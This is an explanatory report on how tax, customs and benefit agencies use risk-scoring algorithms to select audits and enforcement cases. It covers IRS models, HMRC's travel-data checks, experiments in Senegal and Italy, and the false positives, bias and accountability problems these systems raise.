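# Human oversight of automated decisions in tax, customs and prosecution

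## The decisions at issue and the claim that machines make them better

Tax agencies, customs services and prosecutors enforce rules on far more people, companies and shipments than they can examine, so they have to choose which returns to audit, which containers to open, and which suspects and documents to pursue. For most of these agencies' history, officials relied on rules of thumb, tip-offs and experience to make those choices. Many agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI), software that draws predictions or recommendations from data, for part of this work.

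Tax agencies are among the heaviest users of AI in government. The OECD, in *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026), reports that tax agencies in over 90% of the 50-odd countries in its tax administration forum had AI or were introducing it in 2023, up from a little over 40% in 2018. They use it most to detect fraud and evasion. The World Bank, in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gives a lower figure of 62% for revenue agencies worldwide, but doesn't count those still installing their systems.

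Supporters say these systems work faster and more consistently than officials and cannot be bribed. Opponents reply that a person must check the result and answer for it, and that everything still depends on who runs the system. A case passes through several decisions with very different consequences for the person involved, though both sides tend to talk about "the decision" as if there were only one.

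### From data to appeal

Usually, an agency gathers data, a system turns the data into scores, and the agency uses the scores to select cases. Officials then investigate those cases and reach a finding, which the person concerned may appeal. The finding is an assessment in a tax case, a bill for duty in a customs case and a charge in a criminal case.

A recent Moroccan operation included most of these steps, according to *Morocco’s Customs AI Audits $65m in Imports, Recovers $5m in Undervaluation*, a news story that relies on unnamed sources. The customs investigation unit used software to search a large volume of import data for files where invoice prices did not fit the reference values for similar goods. It looked especially for importers who repeatedly brought in similar goods at very different prices. Officials did most of the work after that. They compared the invoices with foreign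 customs data and suppliers' prices, and traced the sequence of shipments and payments. They audited imports worth nearly 650 million dirhams ($65 million) and recovered close to 50 million dirhams in duties, fines and related charges.

The early steps are invisible to the person concerned, who rarely learns that a score exists. Selection brings a letter, a held container or a suspended payment. An investigation can mean months of producing records and paying lawyers, even for someone who turns out to owe nothing. A finding can bring a debt, a penalty or a seizure, and a case that goes on to a prosecutor can end in prison. An appeal can undo a wrong finding, though often only after the person has lost money or a job.

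The law professor William Byrnes (2026), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Tax Authority Auditing, Enforcement, and Detection*, argues that agencies should keep selection, investigation and decision separate, because each has its own standard of evidence and its own legal authority. So evidence that a machine is good at selecting cases does not yet show that it should make findings. A bad finding also does more harm than a bad selection, because it takes someone's money rather than wasting an auditor's week and trying a taxpayer's patience.

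### Some terms

A *risk score* is a number that a system assigns to a tax return, shipment or person to rank it by how likely or how costly a breach is. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has a model that scores each line of a company's return and then the return as a whole. Byrnes insists that such a score is a lead, not proof of guilt. In his example, a score of "94" alone is useless to an auditor, but "gross margin differs materially from comparable filers" gives the auditor something to check.

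*Precision* is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be real breaches. If inspectors open 100 flagged containers and find undeclared goods in 30, precision is 30%. A *false positive* is a compliant person or shipment that the system flags, like each of the other 70 containers. Precision does not count breaches the system fails to flag, so a system can have high precision and still miss most breaches.

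*Discretion* is an official's power to choose among lawful outcomes by their own judgement, such as whether to fine a trader for a late declaration or only give a warning. An *override* is an official's decision to depart from a system's recommendation, such as by removing an item from a model's audit list. *Human review* is examination of a system's output by a person who has the power, time and information to change it, which excludes an officer who approves three hundred alerts an hour.

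### Advice, defaults and decisions

How much depends on review varies with what happens if nobody intervenes.

Some systems only advise. The WTO's *Smarter Screening* describes software that flags possible anomalies in X-ray images for Lithuanian customs analysts. In the United States, an IRS model picks the three issues on an individual's return that most deserve an audit, and the examiner and their manager can add or remove issues. TIGTA, the inspector general that oversees the IRS, describes this arrangement in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). At a seminar in September 2026, Tunisia's finance and customs services also presented their plans as a decision aid that does not replace human expertise, according to allAfrica's *Tunisie* (2026).

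Other systems set a default, an outcome that stands unless someone acts. The South African Revenue Service (SARS) collects data from employers, banks, medical schemes and retirement funds, calculates a person's income tax and issues the assessment. SARS's *How does Auto-Assessment work* (2026) says that taxpayers who agree with the assessment need do nothing and those who disagree should file a return. It promises to pay refunds of 100 rand or more within 72 hours. According to IT-Online, silence counts as agreement. A person whose assessment omits a deduction therefore loses money by not responding.

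*Over 5 million taxpayers auto-assessed as 2025 filing season gets underway* (The Citizen, 2025) reports that the agency issued 5.8 million of these assessments in 2025 and that taxpayers had so far left 99.6% of them unchanged. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the three-month filing season was only just opening and the figure would be much the same if most people had never checked. *Nearly 2 million auto-assessed as SARS introduces enhancements* (SAnews, 2026) reports that the agency expected to issue more than six million in 2026.

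A few systems make decisions themselves. In Uzbekistan, customs software cleared over 80,000 declarations worth $5 billion in 2024 without any employee taking part, and cut processing time from two or three hours to seconds. These figures come from *Komite Pabean Republik Uzbekistan*, a customer story by IBM, which helped build the system.

These categories overlap in practice. Advice that an overworked official never has time to question works as a default, even if the agency calls it advice.

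### The case for machines

OBOZ.UA's *ИИ-таможенник* ("The AI customs officer"), an opinion column by Vitaliy Kyro about Ukraine's customs service, makes a strong case for automation. Kyro asks readers to imagine an officer who works without breaks, compares each declaration with thousands of similar shipments in seconds, and can't be bribed or phoned for a favour. He concedes that software won't replace a sniffer dog or an investigator who knows the local smugglers. But he argues that the largest losses come from understated values, manipulated product codes and sham intermediaries, which he thinks large-scale comparison detects better than human inspectors do.

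That argument bundles together four claims, about speed, accuracy, consistency and integrity, and a system can satisfy one while failing another.

*Speed* is the easiest to show. The Uzbek figures are an example, though clearing a declaration in seconds does not mean clearing it correctly. Speed also frees staff. By automating the sorting of individual returns, the IRS could move 14 employees to audits, which its managers estimate could add about $26.1 million a year in tax assessments. That gain would come from the extra auditors, even if the model sorted returns no better than the employees had.

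*Accuracy* is harder to judge, partly because people mean different things by it. TIGTA describes a pilot of another IRS model, which selects whole returns for audit. The model would have produced more assessed tax per hour of examination but also more audits that ended with no change to the return, so it was better on audit yield (the unpaid tax an audit finds) and worse on precision. IRS managers had not decided whether to deploy it. TIGTA also found that the IRS had no adequate process for establishing whether its AI models performed better than the methods they replaced. That doesn't show that the models are worse, but an agency that has used machine learning for years ought to be able to tell whether they are better.

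Even an accurate prediction may change little. The IGC, a research centre on economic growth, reports that in one Indian state, inspections guided by machine learning accurately identified ghost firms but did not necessarily increase enforcement. The models had learned from proxies that only loosely matched violations the state could legally act on. In Senegal, officials were less likely to carry out full audits selected by an algorithm than those selected by inspectors. The World Bank draws the same lesson from tax and deforestation cases. It also explains that agencies keep trying because an office that can investigate only a small share of its cases gains a lot from any improvement in choosing where to look first.

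*Consistency* means treating like cases alike. Kyro argues that an algorithm applies the same criteria to every declaration, regardless of whether a company has friends in the service. This is nearly true by construction for a fixed model, and it is a real advantage over officers with different habits, although a model can also repeat the same error in every similar case. The advantage weakens when an agency retrains or updates the model, because two identical declarations a month apart may then get different scores without any change of policy.

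*Integrity* is Kyro's main concern. He argues that software can't be bribed or intimidated, and that it keeps a log, so anyone who changes its output by hand leaves a timestamped record. But he also wants an independent targeting centre outside the customs hierarchy, regular publication of anomalies in declared values, and criminal liability for officials who alter the algorithm's decisions afterwards. Without these, he warns, the same people will end up adjusting the system to suit themselves. So his claim is that machines reduce corruption if someone honest controls the settings.

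### The case for people

The opposing case also separates into claims that can stand or fall on their own.

One is that *someone must answer for the decision*. The World Bank notes that when an algorithm contributes to a wrong result, responsibility could lie with its developer, the vendor, the agency that bought it or the official who used it, while legal doctrine developed around human intent and causation. Under Byrnes's test, an agency that cannot name the accountable person or office before deployment is not ready to deploy. Kyro's log only partly meets this requirement. It records every decision and every manual change, so the agency can use it to identify an officer who altered a result. But if the software got the result wrong and nobody altered it, the log does not show which official must answer for it.

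Another is that *a person must be able to change the outcome*. This applies to both the official inside the agency and the individual outside it. The IRS states that a human examiner reviews every case its AI selects, but *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025), a survey of AI at the US Treasury and the IRS, reports experts' warnings that auditors may be reluctant to override the software. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), reviewers must know that they may override the system, have trained on cases where it was wrong, and see its confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding it must not damage their careers. Outside the agency, a South African taxpayer who finds a wrong figure from an employer in an automatic assessment cannot edit it, and has to get the employer to correct the data first.

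The integrity claim conflicts with the need to correct machine errors, because an agency worried about bribes wants manual changes to be rare and treated as suspicious, while one worried about machine error wants them to be easy and routine. Kyro limits his criminal penalty to changes made after the fact, which helps, but an honest officer might still hesitate to correct a bad score at a late stage.

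The remaining claim is that *results depend on the skill and honesty of the operators*. Kyro's warning about tuning addresses their honesty. As for skill, the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough qualified employees to support or develop its AI tools.

### Faster and less accurate: the Child Benefit checks

The UK tax authority, HMRC, also pays Child Benefit, broadly to parents who live in the UK. To find claimants who had moved abroad, it had the Home Office match airline travel data against benefit records. This is much simpler than machine learning, but the chain is the same. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2026) documents what happened when HMRC sped up the process.

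In a pilot between March and December 2024, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant was still working in the UK, and dropped the 12% of matches where they found them. HMRC suspended payments to 3,656 people while it made further enquiries. It found an ineligible claimant in 61% of those enquiries, compared with 50% of its other Child Benefit checks.

HMRC then opened 23,794 enquiries between August and October 2025, roughly twenty times the pilot's monthly pace. The experienced staff were not available, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the payroll check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process, after payments had stopped. On the National Audit Office's comparable measure, the share of investigated matches that proved ineligible fell from 54% to 38%. The comparison is imperfect because the new match looked back five years instead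 of twelve months, and HMRC attributes the fall to its decision to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone.

The absolute numbers are less open to argument. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), told a parliamentary committee that about 23,700 cases had closed by late July 2026. About 9,300 claimants, or 39%, were ineligible. The other 14,400 were false positives, and each had lost a regular payment for a time. Results were worst in Northern Ireland, because people who flew out and came home through the Republic and across the land border looked as if they had never returned. HMRC opened enquiries on 826 claimants there, all flagged by the same matching rule, and confirmed 744 of them, or 90%, as eligible.

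HMRC puts the savings at £60 million, compared with the £128 million it had first assumed for the year. It had not made any one senior official accountable for the exercise, and operational staff dropped the early payroll check without a formal risk assessment. When HMRC started again in March 2026, it restored the check and at first took on only 50 new cases a week. Almost half of the roughly 650 cases closed since then have involved ineligible claimants.

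## How tax returns are scored for audit

HMRC found its Child Benefit cases by applying one rule to two sets of records. Most tax evasion is harder to spot than a missing return flight, so agencies choosing whom to audit use much more data and often a statistical model. The IRS is the best-documented example, although it keeps the details of its models secret so that people can't tailor their returns to avoid selection.

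### From a return to an audit

Scoring starts with the tax return and information others have given the agency about the taxpayer. US employers report the wages they pay, and the IRS also holds state records of child custody, birth records and data on prisoners, according to *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024).

Software matches the return against these records, and the IRS handles many contradictions at this stage. It corrects arithmetic errors and adjusts some returns that conflict with third-party reports. When two people claim the same child, it may just write to them and ask them to resolve the conflict. The scoring models therefore mostly assess returns where the evidence is less clear.

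Next, the software turns each return into *features*, the numbers a model takes as input. A research model of IRS audits in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used 500 features, including every figure the taxpayer entered on the form. The model converts each return's features into a risk score, the agency ranks the returns by score, and auditors work down the list until their time runs out. In some IRS programmes, an examiner first reads each selected return and picks out the issues worth pursuing.

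The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by mail. The taxpayer gets a letter asking for proof of a few items, and if no reply arrives by the deadline, the IRS generally disallows the claim.

Audit results ought to be fed back into the model. TIGTA found this step weak at the IRS, partly because of timing. The first audits of 2021 returns began in October 2022, and the model that picks issues on individual returns made its last run on those returns in February 2023, when there were hardly any results to learn from. Audits of larger companies take more than a year on average. TIGTA advised using the results even if they arrive too late for the same year's returns. The IRS could then drop issues that never produce anything and add issues that examiners keep finding on their own.

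### Rules, models and networks

The simplest way to score a return is with a *rule*, such as "flag any return that claims a child whom custody records place with someone else". Anyone can read a rule and dispute it, but it catches only what its author thought of. Tax agencies still rely heavily on rules. The IRS's Dependent Database, for example, combines them with risk scores to check claims for the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment through the tax system to low- and middle-income workers.

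A *supervised model* learns from returns that auditors have already checked. It uses the audit results to find the combination of features that best separates the bad returns from the good ones. The IRS has used such models since the 1970s, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022). Older models give each feature a weight and add up the weighted values. Newer ones, such as random forests and gradient boosting, combine many small decision trees and can treat a large fuel bill as normal for a haulier but odd for a dentist.

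*Anomaly detection* doesn't need past audit results. The model learns how the lines on a return usually relate to each other and gives a high score to returns that break the pattern. The IRS uses this method to score company returns line by line and to pick issues on individual returns. It might catch a scheme that no auditor has seen before. But it can also flag legal returns, such as an unusual one from a company whose warehouse burned down, and it will miss a scheme so widely used that it looks normal.

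A *network model* adds the links between taxpayers, which matter most for value added tax (VAT). Each business in a supply chain charges VAT on its sales, subtracts the VAT it paid to suppliers, and pays the difference to the state. In missing-trader fraud, a company imports goods free of VAT, charges VAT when it sells them, and disappears without paying that VAT to the state. Another company then exports the goods and claims a refund of the VAT that the state never received. Each return may look ordinary by itself, so the evidence is in the links between the companies.

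In *Detecting anomalies in heterogeneous population-scale VAT networks*, Alexopoulos, Dellaportas and colleagues (2021) scored all 312,762 businesses registered for VAT in Bulgaria. They first used an ordinary supervised model with 49 features, including each business's sector, its labour costs and how much it traded with businesses that the tax agency already rated as high-risk. They then combined these scores with a table of the trade between every pair of businesses, and extracted the main patterns in how businesses clustered together. A further model revised each business's score based on its place in those patterns, so a company with unremarkable features could rank higher if it belonged to a suspicious cluster.

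The model was trained on 23 months of returns and used to predict the agency's high-risk list for December 2017. It performed better than the version without network data, and the whole calculation took almost three hours on a laptop.

Under the agency's own procedure, rules flagged 15,000 returns each month, further criteria cut these to 500, and audits found that about 100 of the taxpayers had taken part in fraud. The model's 50 highest-scoring businesses included 40 that joined the agency's high-risk list for the first time that month, and its top 200 included 100. Extending the list to the top 500 raised the number to only just over 120, and extending it to the top 2,000 raised it to only just over 140.

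### How many flagged taxpayers are compliant

Four in five of the Bulgarian businesses audited did not turn out to be part of a fraud. Even a good model produces mostly false positives when its target is rare, so this low hit rate doesn't necessarily mean the selection was careless.

In an invented example, 2% of 100,000 taxpayers are evading tax. A model flags 90% of the evaders and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

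- Evaders flagged: 90% of 2,000 = 1,800
- Compliant taxpayers flagged: 5% of 98,000 = 4,900
- Compliant share of all flags: 4,900 ÷ 6,700 = 73%

So nearly three in four flagged taxpayers have done nothing wrong, even though the model classifies most evaders and most compliant taxpayers correctly. If it wrongly flagged only 2.5% of compliant taxpayers, 58% of its flags would still be false. The main reason is the low *base rate*, the share of evaders in the whole population.

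The problem reverses when evasion is common. *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2024) reports that when Pakistan audited firms at random, it found 80% of them evading. By the same calculation, only about 1% of flags would be false at that rate, but the flags would be nearly useless because the agency could choose firms at random and do almost as well.

The base rate also depends on what counts as a breach. Henderson and colleagues counted any understatement of at least $200, and in their sample of US returns almost half of randomly chosen audits found one. Many of those would be honest mistakes on a complicated form. A model can therefore have high precision even if it mainly selects returns with honest mistakes rather than fraud.

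Whether 73% is tolerable depends on what the agency does with a flag. It probably is if a flag leads to an official spending ten minutes on the file, but not if the flag itself stops a family's payments, as in HMRC's travel-data exercise and, far more severely, in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

### Answers only for the cases someone checked

Unlike in the invented example, a real agency knows who is evading only among the taxpayers it has audited, and it chose those taxpayers because they looked suspicious. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are known only for cases someone chose to check.

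The Bulgarian results are hard to interpret because Alexopoulos and colleagues compared their model with the agency's own high-risk list, and counted a flagged business as a false positive if the agency had not audited it for VAT fraud. Some of those businesses may be honest, and others may be fraudsters whom nobody has investigated. The model also used many of the same features as the agency's risk criteria, so to some degree it learned to predict whom the agency would suspect. Its precision of 50% on the top 200 measures agreement with the agency, while the 20% for the agency's own selection comes from actual audits, so the two figures do not show that the model was more than twice as good.

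Selective labels can also reinforce the audit choices that produced them. If an agency audits mainly restaurants, the evasion it finds will be mostly in restaurants, and a model trained on those audits will tend to select more restaurants.

The standard remedy is to audit some people at random. The IRS's National Research Program divides taxpayers into groups by income and credits claimed, then draws returns at random from each group, about 15,000 a year in total. Examiners go through each return almost line by line. The IRS uses the results to train its main scoring system for individuals and to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and what they pay on time. It put the gap at $688 billion for 2021.

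Random audits draw criticism because they subject people whom nobody suspects to a very thorough audit and recover less money than targeted audits. Henderson and colleagues note pressure to conduct fewer of them. Random audits also miss some evasion by people with high incomes, so they measure evasion imperfectly.

In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues analyse Italian data on sole traders, using a method designed for audits that humans had selected. They estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with an equal number chosen by their algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. This estimate is based on past records. Field experiments that compare inspectors with algorithms, such as one in Senegal, are a tougher test.

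Henderson and colleagues asked how much revenue an agency must give up to keep learning. They treated audit selection as a *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A gambler at a row of slot machines has to split their coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In audit selection, each return is a machine and the payout is the tax that an audit would find.

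The methods were tested on random audits from 2006 to 2014, because the result of every audit in that set was known. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000 and received the results a year later. Each also had to estimate average misreporting among all taxpayers, including those it did not select for audit.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate between runs | Audits with no change |
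|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

The greedy method audits the returns with the highest predicted yield and uses its model to estimate the rest. It found the most money, but its estimate of overall misreporting was off by 16% on average.

Adaptive bin sampling, which Henderson and colleagues designed, sorts returns into bins by predicted risk and then draws returns at random, with a higher chance of selection for those in riskier bins. Because the agency knows each return's chance of selection, it can correct for the overrepresentation of riskier returns. A return with a 1-in-50 chance counts as fifty returns, and one with a 1-in-2 chance counts as two. The correction removes the bias at a cost of about 5% of revenue, within the margin of error.

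The estimate is right on average, but in any single run it could easily be 30% too high or too low. Other settings of the method narrow that range to about 25% but lose another $1 million in revenue. Henderson and colleagues argue that public bodies need unbiased figures, and US policy on measuring improper payments has also tended to favor them. A finance ministry that gets only one estimate a year might still question whether it would prefer a consistent error to one that varies widely.

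The researchers were surprised that greedy selection did not keep choosing one type of taxpayer. They think this is probably because misreporting is so hard to predict that the greedy method explored other types by accident. They warn that the same might not happen in a larger population.

### What an audit is worth

The Bulgarian model ranked businesses by how likely they were to be high-risk, while Henderson and colleagues ranked returns by how much tax an audit would find. These two targets can select very different people. The standard way to value an audit is its *expected yield*:

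expected yield = (probability of evasion × unpaid tax if there is evasion) − cost of the audit

Here is another invented example, with two taxpayers.

| | Waiter | Consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of evasion | 90% | 30% |
| Unpaid tax if evading | $800 | $40,000 |
| Cost of the audit | $100 | $3,000 |
| Expected yield | $620 | $9,000 |
| Expected tax found per $1 of cost | $7.20 | $4.00 |

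An agency that ranks by probability audits the waiter, and one that ranks by expected yield audits the consultant.

An agency limited by its budget rather than by a fixed number of audits would audit waiters instead of the consultant. With $3,000, it can audit one consultant and expect to find $12,000, or audit thirty waiters and expect to find $21,600.

Black and colleagues found both reversals in real data. They trained models on about 72,000 random audits from 2010 to 2014 and had each model select 0.644% of taxpayers, the average IRS audit rate. When a random forest ranked people by probability of misreporting, only 3.5% of its audits ended with no change, and they would have found $3.05 billion a year. When the same type of model ranked people by the amount misreported, the no-change rate was 23.3%, but the audits would have found $10.22 billion. A simple linear model, similar to the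 IRS's traditional approach, fell between them, with 12.8% and $6.07 billion. Replacing the linear model with the more accurate classifier would therefore have halved the revenue found.

Ranking returns by the amount misreported, rather than the probability of misreporting, also moved audits back towards high earners. The random audits showed that the top tenth of earners misreported most often and by the largest average amount. Yet the probability model picked nobody from the top fifth and almost entirely people with lower-middle and middle incomes, largely because their misreporting is easier to predict.

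In the study, changing what the probability model predicted worked much better than adding standard fairness constraints to it. Requiring the model to catch evaders at equal rates in every income group cut revenue to $0.69 billion, and the model still selected too few of the highest earners.

The IRS pilot produced more tax per hour but also more no-change audits. Managers have some reason to hesitate over this trade-off, because each no-change audit puts a compliant person through the process for nothing, and the IRS uses the no-change rate to judge how well it selects returns.

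The budget limit had an even larger effect. Audits of the highest earners cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits. When Black and colleagues fixed the budget at $125 million and ranked taxpayers by return per dollar spent, every model selected low-income taxpayers almost exclusively.

Mail audits may be less of a bargain than they appear. They are cheap partly because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission. Black and colleagues cite a study of mail audits of EITC claims in which up to 75% of claimants lost because they sent no reply or an insufficient one, or because the letter never reached them. A model trained on such outcomes may partly be learning to predict who won't answer official letters.

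### The effect on later tax

Expected yield counts only the tax that an audit finds, though an audit can also change what someone pays in later years. Lacoste and Farooq (2026), in *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, include this effect. Leaving aside a term for the burden on the taxpayer, they rank people by:

(tax recovered now + change in future tax) ÷ cost of the audit

An audit's effect on future tax is hard to measure because the people an agency selects for audit differ from those it leaves alone. Pakistan chose its audits completely at random in 2014 and 2015, so the researchers could compare audited taxpayers with similar people who were not audited. They trained several kinds of machine-learning model on the difference and applied them to later years, when officials had resumed targeting audits.

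Researchers calculate that Pakistan's actual audit programme lost almost 173,000 rupees (about $1,700) per audit, while their method of selecting returns would have gained 285,000 rupees (about $2,800). For 2016, the first year after the random audits, a conference poster by Lacoste and Farooq puts the return at $0.21 for each dollar Pakistan spent on audits, against $3.59 under their method. The figures for the alternative selection are predictions, since Pakistan has not run its audits this way.

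Choosing audits to recover more tax immediately can reduce the tax collected later. Audits that uncovered a lot of evasion seem to have pushed some people out of the formal economy, and selecting for quick recovery did worse than selecting for the effect on later tax. In the invented example, if an audit made the consultant pay an expected $10,000 less in future tax, the $9,000 gain would become a $1,000 loss. Farooq (2025) adds that taxpayers also learn from an audit how capable the state is. This effect probably varies a great deal between countries, and may not occur at all where a business can't easily disappear from the register.

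### Which evasion to look for

An agency also decides what kind of evasion its model should look for. Elzayn and colleagues show that this decision can greatly affect who is audited. They studied 148 million US returns for 2014 and about 780,000 audits, and estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers.

The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from first names, surnames and neighbourhoods. They calculated the gap in two ways, one that tends to understate it and one that tends to overstate it, so the result is a range. They checked the approach against North Carolina voter records, where people had stated their race.

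Since the IRS can't see race, its software was unlikely to be treating identical returns differently. Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants heavily, which explains part of the gap. But even among EITC claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Differences in evasion did not explain this, because the IRS still audited Black claimants more than others who had underpaid by similar amounts.

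To find the cause, the researchers used the random audits to simulate different targets. A model designed to detect wrongly claimed credits, which the IRS says is the purpose of its main programme for EITC claimants, selected Black claimants more often than others. It selected them less often when it was designed to detect the largest total underpayment from any source.

The biggest underpayers among EITC claimants are people with business income who report so little of it that they appear to qualify for the credit. They are disproportionately not Black. A model that scores returns only on wrongly claimed credits gives them low priority, because much of what they owe is ordinary tax on unreported income. Returns from Black claimants more often appear to break the complicated rules on who may claim a child, which the model is designed to detect. The model's design also seems to widen the racial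 gap in audits, since the gap was larger than differences in wrongly claimed credits would explain.

The IRS's choice can be defended, since estimates of improper EITC payments hover around 25% and checking a child's eligibility by mail costs little. Under the simulated alternative, the IRS would audit more business income, which costs more per audit but would detect more unpaid tax overall. The high audit rate for EITC claimants also stems partly from a 1997 political deal, in which Republicans in Congress agreed to preserve the credit's funding in exchange for tougher enforcement. Federal law requires the IRS to measure improper payments but doesn't set how many claimants it must audit beyond that. The deal and a view about which rule-breaking matters most therefore shaped the audit list long before any software ranked it.

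*Balancing Innovation and Oversight* reports that the IRS has acknowledged the disparity and is developing new tools, and that newer models for refundable credits outperformed earlier methods in pilots. The survey attributes the disparity to biased training data, but Elzayn and colleagues trace much of it to what the models are trained to predict. If they are right, models that identify wrongly claimed credits more accurately could still leave the disparity in place.

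### What the IRS does in 2026

GAO counted 126 uses of AI in the IRS's internal inventory for June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. Of these, 43 dealt with tax compliance and fraud, including 18 that were in operation. The inventory left out several AI tools for building criminal cases that GAO identified. The IRS is also trying out commercial products. The personal finance site Money, citing a report by Tax Notes, says the IRS paid the data company Palantir $1.8 million under a contract to test three AI models for selecting cases.

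According to GAO, in most compliance uses the AI gives a score or recommendation and an official decides whether to open an audit. The Dependent Database was an exception in the period that Elzayn and colleagues studied. It selected about three-quarters of the EITC returns that the IRS audited for 2014, and no examiner reviewed the selections. This seems to conflict with the IRS's statement that a human examiner reviews every case its AI selects. Both can be true if the IRS counts the examiner who conducts the audit, but by then the taxpayer has received the audit letter and may be waiting for a frozen refund.

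There is still little evidence on results. The IRS began using its line-scoring model for mid-sized companies in March 2021, but four years later TIGTA found that the responsible division had no specific data on how the resulting audits turned out. The model for large partnerships had led to 82 audits of 2021 returns by April 2024, but results were not yet available because such audits can take years. The IRS agreed to measure results properly, subject to staffing, but the federal listing of inspectors' reports shows TIGTA's recommendations as open.

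Staffing is now the larger obstacle. The IRS had planned to raise its audit rate for large partnerships from 0.1% to 1% by tax year 2026, which TIGTA considers unlikely after budget cuts. The research unit that builds many of the models lost 63 AI staff between January and May 2025, and the team that oversees AI use lost more than three-quarters of its members. An official told GAO that the IRS may never deploy one model for ranking returns because it may have nobody to carry out the audits. Fewer audits also mean fewer results for training the models. Officials expect this to hurt most when a new tax law changes how people behave and the old results no longer apply.

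## Algorithms against officials in choosing audits and valuing property

The IRS still can't say whether its models choose audits better than the methods they replaced. Senegal's tax administration has tested algorithms against its own officials twice. Its inspectors chose better audits than an algorithm did, but an algorithm valued property in the capital, Dakar, far more accurately than officials did.

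### Inspectors against a risk score

Before 2018, inspectors chose all of Senegal's business audits. They had rules of thumb, such as avoiding firms with low sales or a recent audit, but no formula. The tax administration then agreed to an experiment in which inspectors chose about half of the annual audit programme and a risk score determined the other half. The programme included full audits, in which a team visits the firm and can keep requesting information for up to a year, and desk audits, in which one inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Researchers also picked a small share of the desk audits at random.

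Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, report that audits selected by an algorithm's score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits selected by inspectors. The algorithm-selected audits also detected 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

An early draft by Bachas and colleagues explains how the score worked. The team merged each firm's tax returns with customs records, government payments to contractors and reports from the firm's trading partners. From these they calculated ten indicators of two kinds:

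- Four *discrepancies*, which are conflicts within one firm's data. For example, a firm might declare lower sales than its imports and government contracts imply.
- Six *anomalies*, which are differences from firms of similar size in the same sector, such as an unusually low profit margin.

A discrepancy earned between one and ten points depending on its size. An anomaly earned one point if the firm was in the most extreme tenth of its group. The researchers gave discrepancies more weight, because a low margin may only mean bad management or a bad year. They then added everything up:

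risk score = sum over the past four years of [weight of the year × sum of (weight of the indicator × points)]

Recent years counted slightly more in the scores. The firms with the highest scores in each tax office went on the audit list, and a committee removed a few state-owned companies and some recently audited firms.

The researchers set these weights by judgement instead of using a model to learn them from past audits, partly so that inspectors could understand why a firm was on the list and partly because the administration had few digital records of audit results. They tried a random forest early on, and it predicted past evasion about as well as the simple indicators. The later paper estimates that a machine-learning version would have raised detected evasion only moderately, but this estimate suffers from the selective labels problem.

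The size of the inspectors' advantage is uncertain. The figures of 17 points and 47% come from a revision in the *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). The 2025 version gave 18 points and 89%. A 2021 draft, *How to target enforcement at scale*, found similar evasion rates under both methods, although inspectors' cases brought in larger sums because the firms were larger. At a 2024 seminar, Brockmeyer reported similar amounts of evasion and said the algorithm's audits were faster and needed fewer staff.

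The early drafts relied on incomplete audit results, so the later figures deserve more trust. Reyes Retana and Smith (2026), who check research code for the World Bank, reproduced every table and figure in the main text of the paper. Their check rules out mistakes in running the analysis, but not gaps in the audit records. The estimate moved from 89% to 47% between versions, so it is still a weak basis for a precise claim. In every version, the score found no more evasion than the inspectors did.

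The result on corruption makes sense. The score determined which firms were audited, but the same inspectors still conducted the audit and decided what the firm owed, which is when a bribe would be most useful. Bribery is hard to measure. According to EDI (2018), the research programme that supported the project, the plan was to survey firms with methods such as a *list experiment*, in which firms say how many statements on a list are true but not which ones, so nobody has to admit to a particular bribe.

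### What Italian and French audits can show

The Italian estimates look much better for algorithms, though they come from past records. In the published version of their paper, Battaglini and colleagues estimate that replacing the worst tenth of audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would increase detected evasion by up to 39% and tax recovered by 29%.

To calculate this, the researchers needed to know what the replacement audits would have found. Italy's revenue agency has five years to audit a return, so it audits some returns that it passed over in an earlier year. The researchers drew their replacements from these returns because they could look up the results.

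Officials had chosen all of those later audits too, so the 39% shows how much an algorithm could gain by picking the best of the cases that officials eventually chose. It is weaker evidence of how well the algorithm would do among the returns that nobody ever audits, which are the vast majority, since the agency audits only about 2% of sole traders' returns.

Battaglini and colleagues also made a more cautious estimate, which assumes that average audits replace the worst tenth. Those worst audits produced only 3.1% of detected evasion, and replacing them would raise detected evasion by 6.5% and recovered tax by 7.4%. Most of the difference between 6.5% and 39% depends on whether the algorithm can find excellent cases among unaudited returns. Neither estimate allows for inspectors who don't carry out the audits they are given, as happened in Senegal.

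French figures seem to favour officials. France's tax authority completed a data-mining project in 2023 at an estimated cost of €34.5 million, according to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Data matching produced 44% of audits that year but less than 14% of the tax and penalties assessed, according to figures from the national audit court, the Cour des comptes, cited at a meeting of the Assemblée nationale's finance committee. The speaker who cited them, who objected to using AI to justify staff cuts, added that audits started by officials yielded nearly five times as much on average as those from data mining.

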